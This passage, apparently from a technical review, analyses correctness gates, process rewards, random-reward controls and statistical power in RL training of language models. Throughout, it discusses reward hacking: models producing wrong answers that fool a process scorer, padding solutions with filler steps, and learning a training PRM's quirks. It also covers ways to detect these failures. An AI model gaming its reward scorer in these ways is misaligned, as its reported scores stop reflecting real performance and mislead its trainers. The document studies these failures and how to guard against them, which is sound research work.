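No gate: R = λ·d + (1 − λ)·o

Soft gate: R = λ·g·d + (1 − λ)·o

Hard gate: R = λ·o·d + (1 − λ)·o

In the soft gate, g is 1 for a correct answer and smaller for a wrong one. For a wrong answer, g can be a fixed fraction or, for code, the share of tests the program passes.

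The table shows the scores of four answers to the problem about Ana's pens, with λ = 0.5 and g = 0.5 for wrong answers. The numbers in brackets are the advantages under standard normalisation if the four answers form one group.

| Answer | Dense score | No gate | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with sound working | 0.97 | 0.99 (+1.66) | 0.99 (+1.58) | 0.99 (+1.48) |
| Right, with no working | 0.05 | 0.53 (−0.23) | 0.53 (+0.14) | 0.53 (+0.36) |
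| Wrong, late slip | 0.68 | 0.34 (−0.99) | 0.17 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.92) |
| Wrong, but fools the scorer | 0.95 | 0.48 (−0.44) | 0.24 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.92) |

Both correct answers score higher than both wrong ones in every column, but the gates still change the update. Without a gate, the correct answer that shows no working gets a negative advantage, because the wrong answers' dense credit raises the group's average. The hard gate makes that advantage positive and doubles the penalty for the answer that exploits the scorer.

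The difference is larger in an all-wrong group. If the group contained only the two wrong answers, the one that fools the scorer would get +1 and the one with the late slip would get −1. This soft gate would give the same advantages as no gate, because a fixed fraction g cancels in the normalisation just as λ does. Under the hard gate, both advantages would be 0. A soft gate based on tests passed gives more protection, because a program that passes no tests earns no dense credit.

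A hard gate can therefore restore accuracy by removing the updates from all-wrong groups or by improving those from mixed groups. An arm that keeps the ungated reward but skips all-wrong groups would separate these two effects.

Designs also differ in the minimum reward they guarantee for a right answer. Under the product reward in *HaPRL*, a right answer with a process score of 0 earns no more than a wrong one. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, gives every right answer 0.25 and adds a gated step score with a weight of 0.75.

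### A gate ablation with 46 test problems

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared all three designs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used HiMath, their own set of three-part maths problems in which the last part is usually a proof. Training prompts included solutions to the first two parts, but test prompts did not. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each response was correct and gave its reasoning a whole-number score p from 1 to 5. With the hard gate, a wrong answer earned 0 and a right one earned

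0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4)

The ungated arm's reward was a linear combination of correctness and process score. The paper describes the soft gate only as letting wrong answers earn some reward. It measures hacking as the share of wrong responses with a process score of at least 3.

| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 | Average process score | Wrong responses scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
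| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 3.21 | 34.2% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 3.89 | 0.0% |

The column of problems solved is based on the paper's split of 151 problems into 105 for training and 46 for testing. By that count, the best and worst arms differ by only three problems. Elsewhere in the study, three runs that differed only in their random seed solved 15, 19 and 20 problems, so chance could easily produce a gap of three.

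Tuning could also explain the gap. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of values for the constants 0.6 and 4 with the hard gate, and accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 45.7%, with an average of 42.1%. The table shows the best of the nine, but the paper reports only one result for each of the other two designs. Both of those results fall in the weaker part of the range, which seems to show that changing the constants matters about as much as removing the gate, although the paper treats it as support for the gate.

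The hack rate of 0.0% looks like much stronger evidence, but it probably follows from the definition of the gate. Suppose that no wrong response really scored 3 or more, so that each scored at most 2. Even if every right response scored 5, the average process score would be at most

0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37

The reported average over the test responses is 3.89. Unless the two columns describe different sets of responses, many wrong responses must have scored 3 or more. The most likely explanation is that the paper counted process credit after the gate had set it to zero for every wrong answer. In that case, the figure would be 0.0% regardless of how the model behaved. To test for a change in behaviour, an independent judge should score the reasoning in wrong answers from all three arms without the gate.

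The soft gate is especially hard to interpret because the runs used two rollouts per prompt. If the gate multiplied wrong answers' process credit by a fixed fraction, and right answers always outranked wrong ones, standard normalisation would produce the same updates with or without the gate. The one-problem difference between the soft-gate and no-gate arms would then be due to chance.

The hard gate also used the same judge, o3-mini, as the process scores and the final grading, so a proof that fooled it could pass all three checks. Tu and colleagues had two other judges regrade answers from a second model trained with the hard gate. Those judges accepted 18 and 17 answers, compared with 19 for o3-mini. This suggests that the model hadn't learned to exploit o3-mini in particular, but a disagreement of one or two problems is large compared with a gap of three.

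### Stronger evidence from code

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same three designs with a more independent gate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about a programming problem and then write the code. A learned reward model scored the reasoning from 0 to 1, and unit tests checked the code. The hard gate added the reasoning score only if the code passed every test, the soft gate multiplied it by the share of tests passed, and the ungated reward always added it in full.

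Over the first 500 training steps, the hard gate gave the best results on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, and the ungated reward gave the worst. Without a gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while benchmark performance stagnated, whereas both rose gradually with the hard gate.

This is better evidence of hacking than the H2R ablation because it tracks both the proxy and a separate measure of performance over time. But gating itself may cause part of the contrast. If the gated arm's curve shows the reasoning score after gating, its average can't exceed the share of programs that pass, so it would stay moderate even if the model had learned to exploit the scorer. Gating doesn't cap the benchmark results in this way.

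*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The reward combined a score for the answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed. It collapsed again with double the length limit, so truncation is an unlikely cause.

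Verma's solution was a smooth gate. F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, from 0 to 1, and the gate multiplies the bonus and penalties by

F1 · 1/(1 + e^(−F1))

This value is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the agent did worse without the gate. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because two 500-question evaluations of the same gated model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained difference is larger than the drop in accuracy that prompted the fix.

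### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* does almost the reverse of a hard gate. It counts step scores from a PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the trainer uses only the outcome reward. If every answer is right, the reward produces no update.

For each step, the trainer adds up the PRM scores from that step to the end of the solution. It then subtracts the average of these totals across all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only the late slip, with step scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.10, and a bare guess that scores 0.05. The late slip's totals are 2.04, 1.06 and 0.10, so its steps get advantages of +1.51, +0.30 and −0.87. The guess gets −0.94. Training therefore reinforces the two sound steps even though neither solution reached the right answer.

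The paper argues that these advantages are hard to hack, and proves that they stay the same if every total for a prompt increases by the same amount or the same factor. Padding changes the totals unevenly, so the proof doesn't cover it. If ten filler steps scoring 0.90 each were added to the late slip, the advantage of its faulty third step would change from −0.87 to about +1.00. Using step scores only in all-wrong groups limits how often this can happen, but the formula is unchanged, so it can still happen in those groups.

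The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward in mixed groups | Reward in all-wrong groups | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | None | 24.8% |
| Outcome, with Dr. GRPO | None | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per response | One PRM score per response | 10.0% |
| Outcome | One PRM score per response | 26.7% |
| PRM credit for each step | PRM credit for each step | 21.7% |
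| Outcome | PRM credit for each step (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The paper reports a gain of about 20% over outcome-only training, but this is an average of relative gains. The smaller model's average score rose by 3.0 percentage points, and about 70% of the total improvement came from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the reported 12% gain is 1.6 points, and the largest relative gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from two correct answers out of 30 to three. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, achieved more than half of the smaller model's gain. These results are positive but weak evidence that step scores help in groups where every answer is wrong.

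The two arms without a gate performed much worse, but they don't isolate the effect of restricting the step scores, because removing the gate also removed the answer check and left the PRM to supply the whole reward. The drop from 27.8% to 21.7% shows that the answer check was valuable. The paper's separate sweep of outcome weights comes closer to testing an ungated hybrid.

The paper's hacking curves have a similar limitation. When the reward was one PRM score per response, that score rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. Under VeriGate, the two moved more closely together. However, these runs used only prompts on which every sampled answer was still wrong after a first round of training, so both arms used the PRM almost all the time. The curves therefore compare two ways of using step scores, rather than training with and without a gate.

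A second PRM that played no part in training gave clearer evidence of hacking.

| Reward in training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PRM score per response | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first model's high score nearly disappeared when the second PRM scored it, which suggests the model had learned the training PRM's quirks. The second PRM scored VeriGate's reasoning higher, but VeriGate produced no more correct answers on these prompts.

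The model rewarded with one PRM score per response seemed to hack its reward, but it still learned something useful. After training on the hard prompts from MATH, it averaged 23.4% on the six benchmarks, compared with 14.9% for outcome-only training and 24.7% for VeriGate. Even an exploitable score helped, because outcome-only rewards gave the model almost nothing to learn from on these prompts.

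### How can opposite restrictions both help?

A hard gate is usually compared with an ungated hybrid, and it helps if the scorer's ranking of wrong answers is misleading. VeriGate is compared with an outcome-only reward, and it helps if that ranking is better than no information. The same scorer can meet both conditions at different times, because its scores can be useful early in training and exploitable later.

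VeriGate and a hard gate restrict the dense reward at different stages of training. VeriGate uses the PRM only in groups where the answer check cannot distinguish the responses, and the PRM's influence shrinks as the model solves more problems. Under a hard gate, the dense reward has no effect until the model produces correct answers, and its influence then grows as they become more common.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches in sequence on an 8-billion-parameter model. In the first stage, if fewer than half of the model's eight answers to a problem were right, the trainer split the problem into sub-questions whose answers a program could check. The model earned partial credit for each correct sub-answer, but only if all the earlier ones were correct. In the second stage, a language-model judge scored the quality of the reasoning, and this score counted only if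 the final answer was correct.

| Training | Average accuracy | Steps judged useful | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 55.80% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| Partial credit before success | 65.86% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
| Followed by gated reasoning score | 66.35% | 64.5% | 5,815 |

Nearly all the accuracy gain came from the first stage, which gave dense credit to responses that hadn't solved the problem. The gated stage mainly shortened the solutions. The partial credit was probably safe because it depended on checkable answers rather than a judge's opinion. The sub-questions also gave the model extra information, so the gain can't be attributed to the denser reward alone.

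None of these studies varies both restrictions with the same scorer. Four arms would be enough: step scores only in all-wrong groups, only among right answers, in both, and in neither. If the first arm improved accuracy and the second did not, the scorer would be useful for finding partial progress but not for ranking correct solutions.

### Choosing which rollouts to train on

Step scores can also affect training without being part of the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROF, which samples eight responses to each question and trains on four, with equal numbers of right and wrong responses where possible. It keeps the right responses with the highest average PRM scores. The PROF-Both version keeps the wrong responses with the lowest scores, while PROF-Pos chooses wrong responses at random. The trainer then computes advantages from the outcome reward alone.

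If five of eight answers to the pens problem were right, PROF would keep the two right answers with the best-rated working and two of the three wrong ones. PROF-Both would tend to discard a wrong answer that slipped only after two sound steps, so the model wouldn't be penalised for those steps.

The comparison includes a plain blend, which adds 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward (λ ≈ 0.44). The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

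| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Plain blend | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF-Pos | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF-Both | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

The blend did worse than the outcome reward on all three models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, entropy fell quickly towards zero and responses grew longer and more repetitive. With step scores between 0 and 1, no wrong answer could outrank a right one at the blend's weight of 0.8, so the problem must have come from something else, such as how the blend ranked answers within all-wrong and all-right groups. Ye and colleagues took the weight from an earlier paper, so a different one might have done better.

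PROF generates twice as many responses as the outcome-only arm, which could explain part of its advantage. Ye and colleagues compared the methods at equal estimated compute, and PROF still improved more. They also tested random selection that kept the balance between right and wrong responses, and it did only slightly better than outcome-only training. This suggests that selecting responses with the PRM mattered, not just the balance.

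Selection still pushes the model toward responses that the scorer rates highly. When the team sampled more responses per question but kept only four, accuracy first rose and then fell. Accuracy declined later with PROF-Pos, which uses step scores only for right answers, than with PROF-Both. Keeping a scorer out of the reward formula therefore weakens but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it.

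### What a gate leaves open

A gate on correctness can't prevent exploits among correct answers. Fan and colleagues present it as an advantage that their reward still distinguishes between responses when every answer in a group is correct. But standard normalisation also amplifies tiny score differences that only reflect quirks of the scorer. As accuracy rises, more groups contain only correct answers, and the dense score controls more of the updates. Accuracy may not reveal the problem, because every exploit of this kind comes with a correct answer. Researchers should therefore track the length of correct answers and regrade the reasoning in them with a second scorer.

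Scorers can also be only moderately good at detecting flawed reasoning in correct answers. Ye and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, check the reasoning in 2,000 responses from an untrained model, and it found flaws in 26% of the correct ones. Discarding the half of the correct responses with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

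A hard gate also doesn't help with problems the model never solves. In the VeriGate experiments, after one pass of outcome-only training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still sampled no right answers for 40% of MATH prompts and 78% of prompts from a harder set. Verma warns that if a task is hard enough, gating leaves the model with no useful signal, and suggests partial credit, easier problems or supervised training first. A gated arm that performs no better than an outcome-only arm may therefore have had too few right answers to rank.

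The gate inherits every error of the correctness checker and can make some of them worse. Suppose the checker accepts the wrong answer that the scorer rates highly in the first table. Under the hard gate with λ = 0.5, its reward rises from 0 to 0.98, above the 0.53 for a right answer with no working. The model would then learn to combine an answer that passes the check with reasoning that earns a high dense score. Rejecting a right answer also removes more reward than it would under an ungated hybrid, because the response loses its dense credit as well as its outcome reward. If hacking continues after researchers add a gate, they should test the checker before concluding that dense credit for wrong answers was harmless.

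## When dense rewards raise accuracy, is the density responsible?

A dense reward can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to its density. It may add information that the outcome-only arm lacks, teach the model to write answers in a format the parser can read, or reinforce a habit the model already had. Most of the comparisons described so far can't separate these causes, because each cause needs its own control arm.

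| Possible cause of the gain | How it could raise accuracy | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | The dense scores draw on reference steps or a stronger model | A 0-or-1 reward based on the same information |
| Output format | The model learns to put its answer where the parser looks | A reward for format alone |
| Length limits | A length penalty keeps answers from being cut off | The same penalty in the outcome-only arm |
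| Extra computation | The dense arm gets more updates or more sampled text | An outcome-only arm with matched computation |
| Any additional training | Extra updates steady the model, whatever they teach | A placebo signal |
| Behaviour the model already had | Training makes a good habit more frequent, whatever the reward | A random reward, a second model family and new test questions |

Prompt format alone can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the prompt used the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Testing the model with several prompts before reinforcement learning takes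 little compute and shows how much of a gain could come from format.

### Giving the sparse arm the same information

In the GSM8K comparison by Palandye, Glick and Kaul, only the process reward used reference solutions. The process-only and outcome-only arms therefore differ both in the information behind the reward and in how finely it is graded, so the comparison needs the first control in the table. Their accuracies are in two of the four cells below.

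| | Final answers only | Reference steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 or 1 | Outcome-only arm, 53.8% | Missing |
| Graded reward | Missing | Process-only arm, 63.7% |

The more useful of the missing arms would give a reward of 1 if a response matches at least a set share of the reference steps, and 0 otherwise. This reward uses the reference solutions but is as coarse as the outcome reward. If the arm reached about 64% accuracy, the extra information would explain the gain. If it stayed near 54%, the dense reward's finer scale probably would. A strict threshold would produce more groups in which every response scores 0 than the outcome reward does. Researchers could avoid this by setting the threshold so that the untrained model earns the reward about as often as it answers correctly.

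The other missing arm could score partial solutions as Singh and colleagues did, by how often continuations from them reached the right answer. This gives graded feedback from the final answers alone, although it takes far more sampling. Every arm would also need the length penalty that was part of the process reward.

### A placebo test with shuffled predictions

Wang ran an unusually thorough placebo test in ALFWorld, the household simulation where a small prediction reward had made agents collapse. The trainer added an auxiliary loss, separate from the reward, that trained the model to imitate correct descriptions of its next observation. Placebo arms used the same loss with the wrong text.

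The table shows one run per arm, all with the same random seed. The first column of results averages the last six checks during training.

| Additional training | Success during training | 140-task test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Second pass over the same rollouts | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| Correct predictions | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| Correct predictions, shuffled | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Random words in the prediction format | 73.4% | 87.1% |
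| Random words without the format | 61.5% | 67.9% |

With only the first and third arms, it would have seemed that learning to predict the environment raised success by about 20 points. The second pass over the same rollouts made little difference, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The content of the predictions doesn't explain it either, because a model can't learn how a household works from random words or from descriptions attached to the wrong situations. Another arm added random noise to the updates and reached only 43.2%, so disturbing the model isn't enough. The remaining explanation is training on new text, which Wang interprets as a regulariser, meaning that it steadies training without teaching the task.

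Three runs with correct predictions scored 69.3%, 63.5% and 50.0%, an average of 60.9%. Six runs with the two strongest placebos averaged 66.2%, and three baseline runs averaged 46.7%. The results varied too much between seeds to show that the placebos were better, but they give no sign that correct content helped.

The benefit was also less consistent in other settings. In the simulated shop, the auxiliary loss with correct predictions raised success by 11.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 9.9 with another. With an 8-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, two of the three runs on correct predictions collapsed to zero. The third reached 85.0% on the 140-task test, compared with 79.3% for a run on shuffled predictions and 45.0% for the baseline. The content of the predictions may therefore affect the risk of collapse even if it doesn't produce the gain.

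These signals were losses, so the test doesn't show that the content of dense rewards is useless. An equivalent placebo for a reward would shuffle the dense scores among the rollouts in each group. If four answers to the problem about Ana's pens scored 0.97, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.95, the placebo arm would assign the same four numbers in random order. In an all-wrong group, the mean and spread would not change, so group normalisation would amplify the placebo and the real scores equally. A narrower test would shuffle scores separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones. This would keep any link between the scores and correctness, and remove only the scorer's ranking within each set.

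### Random rewards that raise accuracy

A random reward serves as a placebo control for the whole reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| A response earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | +29.1 |
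| it gives the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| it gives a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards, assigned by coin toss, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Results were similar on AIME 2024, where random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

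The effect depended heavily on the model family. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, but more slowly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse unless the reward was informative.

Shao and colleagues found that part of the explanation is that Qwen models often write Python code in their answers, even though they can't run it. The last column of the table shows the results of making untrained models begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python.

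| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Change when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

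(The paper's own table gives 35.0% for the first model's accuracy without Python, but only the 28.0% in its text fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

Training on random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with Python to 95.6%. The prompting experiment is stronger evidence than this correlation that using Python improves accuracy, because adding one sentence to the prompt produced a 15-point gain without any training. But Python use doesn't explain all of the gains, because accuracy on MATH-500 rose as much as before when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

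A dense reward could raise accuracy in the same way if it happened to favour such a habit more strongly than the outcome reward does. For example, a step scorer that gives code higher scores would make Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate without identifying any good steps. Cheng, Rahman, Ye, Tu and their colleagues all used this model in their experiments, and a random-reward arm would have shown how much of each gain depended on information in the reward.

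### Why do random rewards help?

GRPO's advantages average zero, so a random reward should, on average, raise an answer's probability as much as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues suspected that the accuracy gains from random rewards came from clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, usually 20%, clipping cancels further change in that direction.

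Wu and colleagues show how clipping can favour tokens that are already likely, even when rewards are random. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in its probability but no increases, so random rewards make the token more likely on average. A token at 0.5 can hit both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so its probability changes little or not at all on average.

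When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs improved or declined by chance. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say that large gains don't reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That calculation seems less persuasive than the runs, because under random rewards the ordinary part has no consistent direction and largely averages out over many updates, while even a small bias from clipping can accumulate.

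Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

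They then trained the model on long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This supports contamination as an explanation, but long arithmetic is also a different kind of task from competition questions, and a model may have habits that help only with the competition questions.

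Chen and colleagues object that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable. But they also say that its base model and DeepSeek-R1 both show contamination on this benchmark, so contamination could still explain the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less even though it may also be contaminated, which is better evidence against that explanation.

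They argue that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are right, so a random reward less often reinforces a wrong one. This explains steadier training but does not obviously explain improvement, because a random reward favours right answers no more than wrong ones, however accurate the model is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests this idea with two versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pre-training and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens. Both then learned from the same stored responses and random rewards, but their results differed. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference, which probably comes from what each model had learned beforehand.

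*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen models for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. It classifies a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the study needs to show.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 maths prompts improved the model. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. The two sets differ in both size and variety, so either could be responsible. When the team trained an OLMo 3 model on 100 maths prompts, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%.

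Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because these studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Even without knowing the cause, researchers can guard against the problem by including a second model family and test questions written after the models' training data was collected. The OLMo result also shows that training on random rewards can seriously harm a model's performance, so a model trained on dense rewards may beat the random-reward arm without having learned anything. To detect this, the comparison also has to include the model before fine-tuning.

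### Evidence that density itself can help

The film quotation task in Clay and colleagues' experiments is the cleanest test of density, because the outcome reward and the edit-distance reward use the same information. The 1.7-billion-parameter model never learned the quotation from the outcome reward, but it produced the exact text nearly 50% of the time after training on edit distance.

But for a version of the model that the team had already fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often, the dense reward led to fewer exact matches than the outcome reward did. Under edit distance, a near miss receives almost the same reward as the exact text, so correcting the last few characters adds little reward.

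Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two lines with 67 and 51 whole-number points. The lines share (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the dense reward, a language-model judge gave increasing partial credit for five parts of a reference solution. The table shows how often the model solved the problem in 128 attempts. In two of the arms, the team had first fine-tuned the model towards or away from the right answer.

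| Training | Fine-tuned towards the answer | Original model | Fine-tuned away from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Outcome reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The original model's rise from 3.9% to 92.2% is the most striking gain from a dense reward in this literature, but the judge had access to the reference solution, which the outcome check lacked. As in the GSM8K comparison, that extra information could explain the gain, rather than the density of the reward. The team also tested the model on the same problem it was trained on, so the result can't show whether it became better at mathematics.

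In the last column, the dense reward rose to about 0.6 while the model never gave the right answer. Clay and colleagues see this as partial relearning. The result also shows that partial credit can train a model to produce the early parts of a solution without it producing a complete one.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) avoids the problem of extra information. Its method is called PRIME, like the unrelated 2026 paper on checking reasoning. It trains a second model alongside the first, using only whether each final answer was right, and derives a reward for every token from it:

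token reward = β · log(p_PRM / p_ref)

Here p_PRM is the probability that the second model gives the token, p_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. A token more typical of successful responses earns a positive reward. No human or stronger model labels the steps, so extra information can't explain an advantage over outcome-only training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Group normalisation therefore can't amplify small differences in its token rewards.

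*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* reports an average improvement of 15.1% over the supervised model from which reinforcement learning began. An outcome reward would have produced some of that gain too, so the figure is little evidence about the effect of density. More relevantly, the paper's method, PRIME, was about 2.5 times as sample-efficient as outcome-only training. PRIME has to update a second model at every step, so it saves less computation than it saves samples.

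A placebo would strengthen the comparison. The trainer could shuffle the token rewards within each response, which would keep their total the same but remove the information about which tokens were useful. Any remaining advantage over outcome-only training would have to come from something else, such as the added model's score for the response as a whole.

### Faster learning and a higher final level

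A gain in sample efficiency like PRIME's shows that the model learned faster with a dense reward, but not that it would reach a higher final accuracy. If two arms would eventually reach the same accuracy, the faster one will look better in any comparison that stops before the slower one catches up. In ALFWorld, Wang's agent with the prediction reward and mean-only normalisation began its sharpest improvement about 20 updates before the agent without that reward, and both ended at about the same level. This comparison had only one run per arm.

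The AIME experiment may also have stopped before the outcome-only arm could learn. The starting success rate, 3.9%, was close to that of the 7-billion-parameter model that learned the film quotation only after a long plateau. The outcome-only arm, which ended at 10.2%, might have been on a similar plateau.

To separate learning speed from final accuracy, researchers should train both arms until accuracy stops rising. They can then report each arm's final accuracy, and how many updates and how much computation it took to reach a fixed accuracy.

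### One try or many

Single-try accuracy measures how reliably a model solves problems, while success within many tries comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The untrained model solved the AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts, which corresponds to a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. Dense training made the model reliable at finding a solution it could already find. Clay and colleagues describe their results as teaching behaviour that had negligible probability at the start. That description fits the film quotation better, although even the quotation appeared about once in 200 attempts. When the starting rate on the AIME problem was zero, the dense reward produced no right answers.

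Earlier research found that models trained by reinforcement learning do better than models without it when given few tries, but that the difference disappears as the number of tries grows. This suggested that the training mostly makes models produce solutions they could already find more often.

Single-try accuracy and the share of problems solved within eight tries can rank arms differently. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a single-try accuracy of 50%, but within eight tries the first solves 99.6% of the problems and the second solves 50%. A dense reward that favours one style of solution could push a model towards the second pattern without changing its single-try accuracy.

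The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues provides some evidence that training can take a model beyond its best early attempts. After training on correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on average than the best of 16 responses from the untrained model. The correct reward was itself dense, falling gradually with the distance between the model's number and the right one, because with a 0-or-1 reward the model almost never succeeded and training became unstable. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on the same reward, didn't surpass its own best of 16, so the reward alone wasn't enough for this gain.

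## How many runs and test questions does a reliable comparison need?

Two arms of an ablation can differ by chance because another set of test questions might have favoured the other model, or because another random seed might have produced a better or worse model from the same reward. Adding test questions reduces the error from the choice of questions, but only more training runs can reduce the error from the seed.

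A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to locate items on a computer screen, the seed controls which 8,000 prompts the trainer uses, their order and the sampling of rollouts.

### Chance in the test questions

If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

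Dividing the gap by this standard error gives z. If the models were equally good, z would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In the Stanford student project, the hybrid scored 81% on 100 GSM8K questions and the outcome-only arm scored 74%. The standard error is

√(0.81 × 0.19/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 percentage points. The 7-point gap therefore has a z of about 1.2, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5 to +18.5 points.

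The number of questions needed per arm to detect a true gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the gap, at 80%. If the true rates are 81% and 74%, n is about 550 questions. With 100 questions, the power was only about 22%.

| Comparison on GSM8K | Gap in points | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid over outcome only | 7 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
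| Outcome only over dense only | 9 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Dense only over dense without calibration | 7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Hybrid over dense only | 16 | 6.2 | 2.6 |

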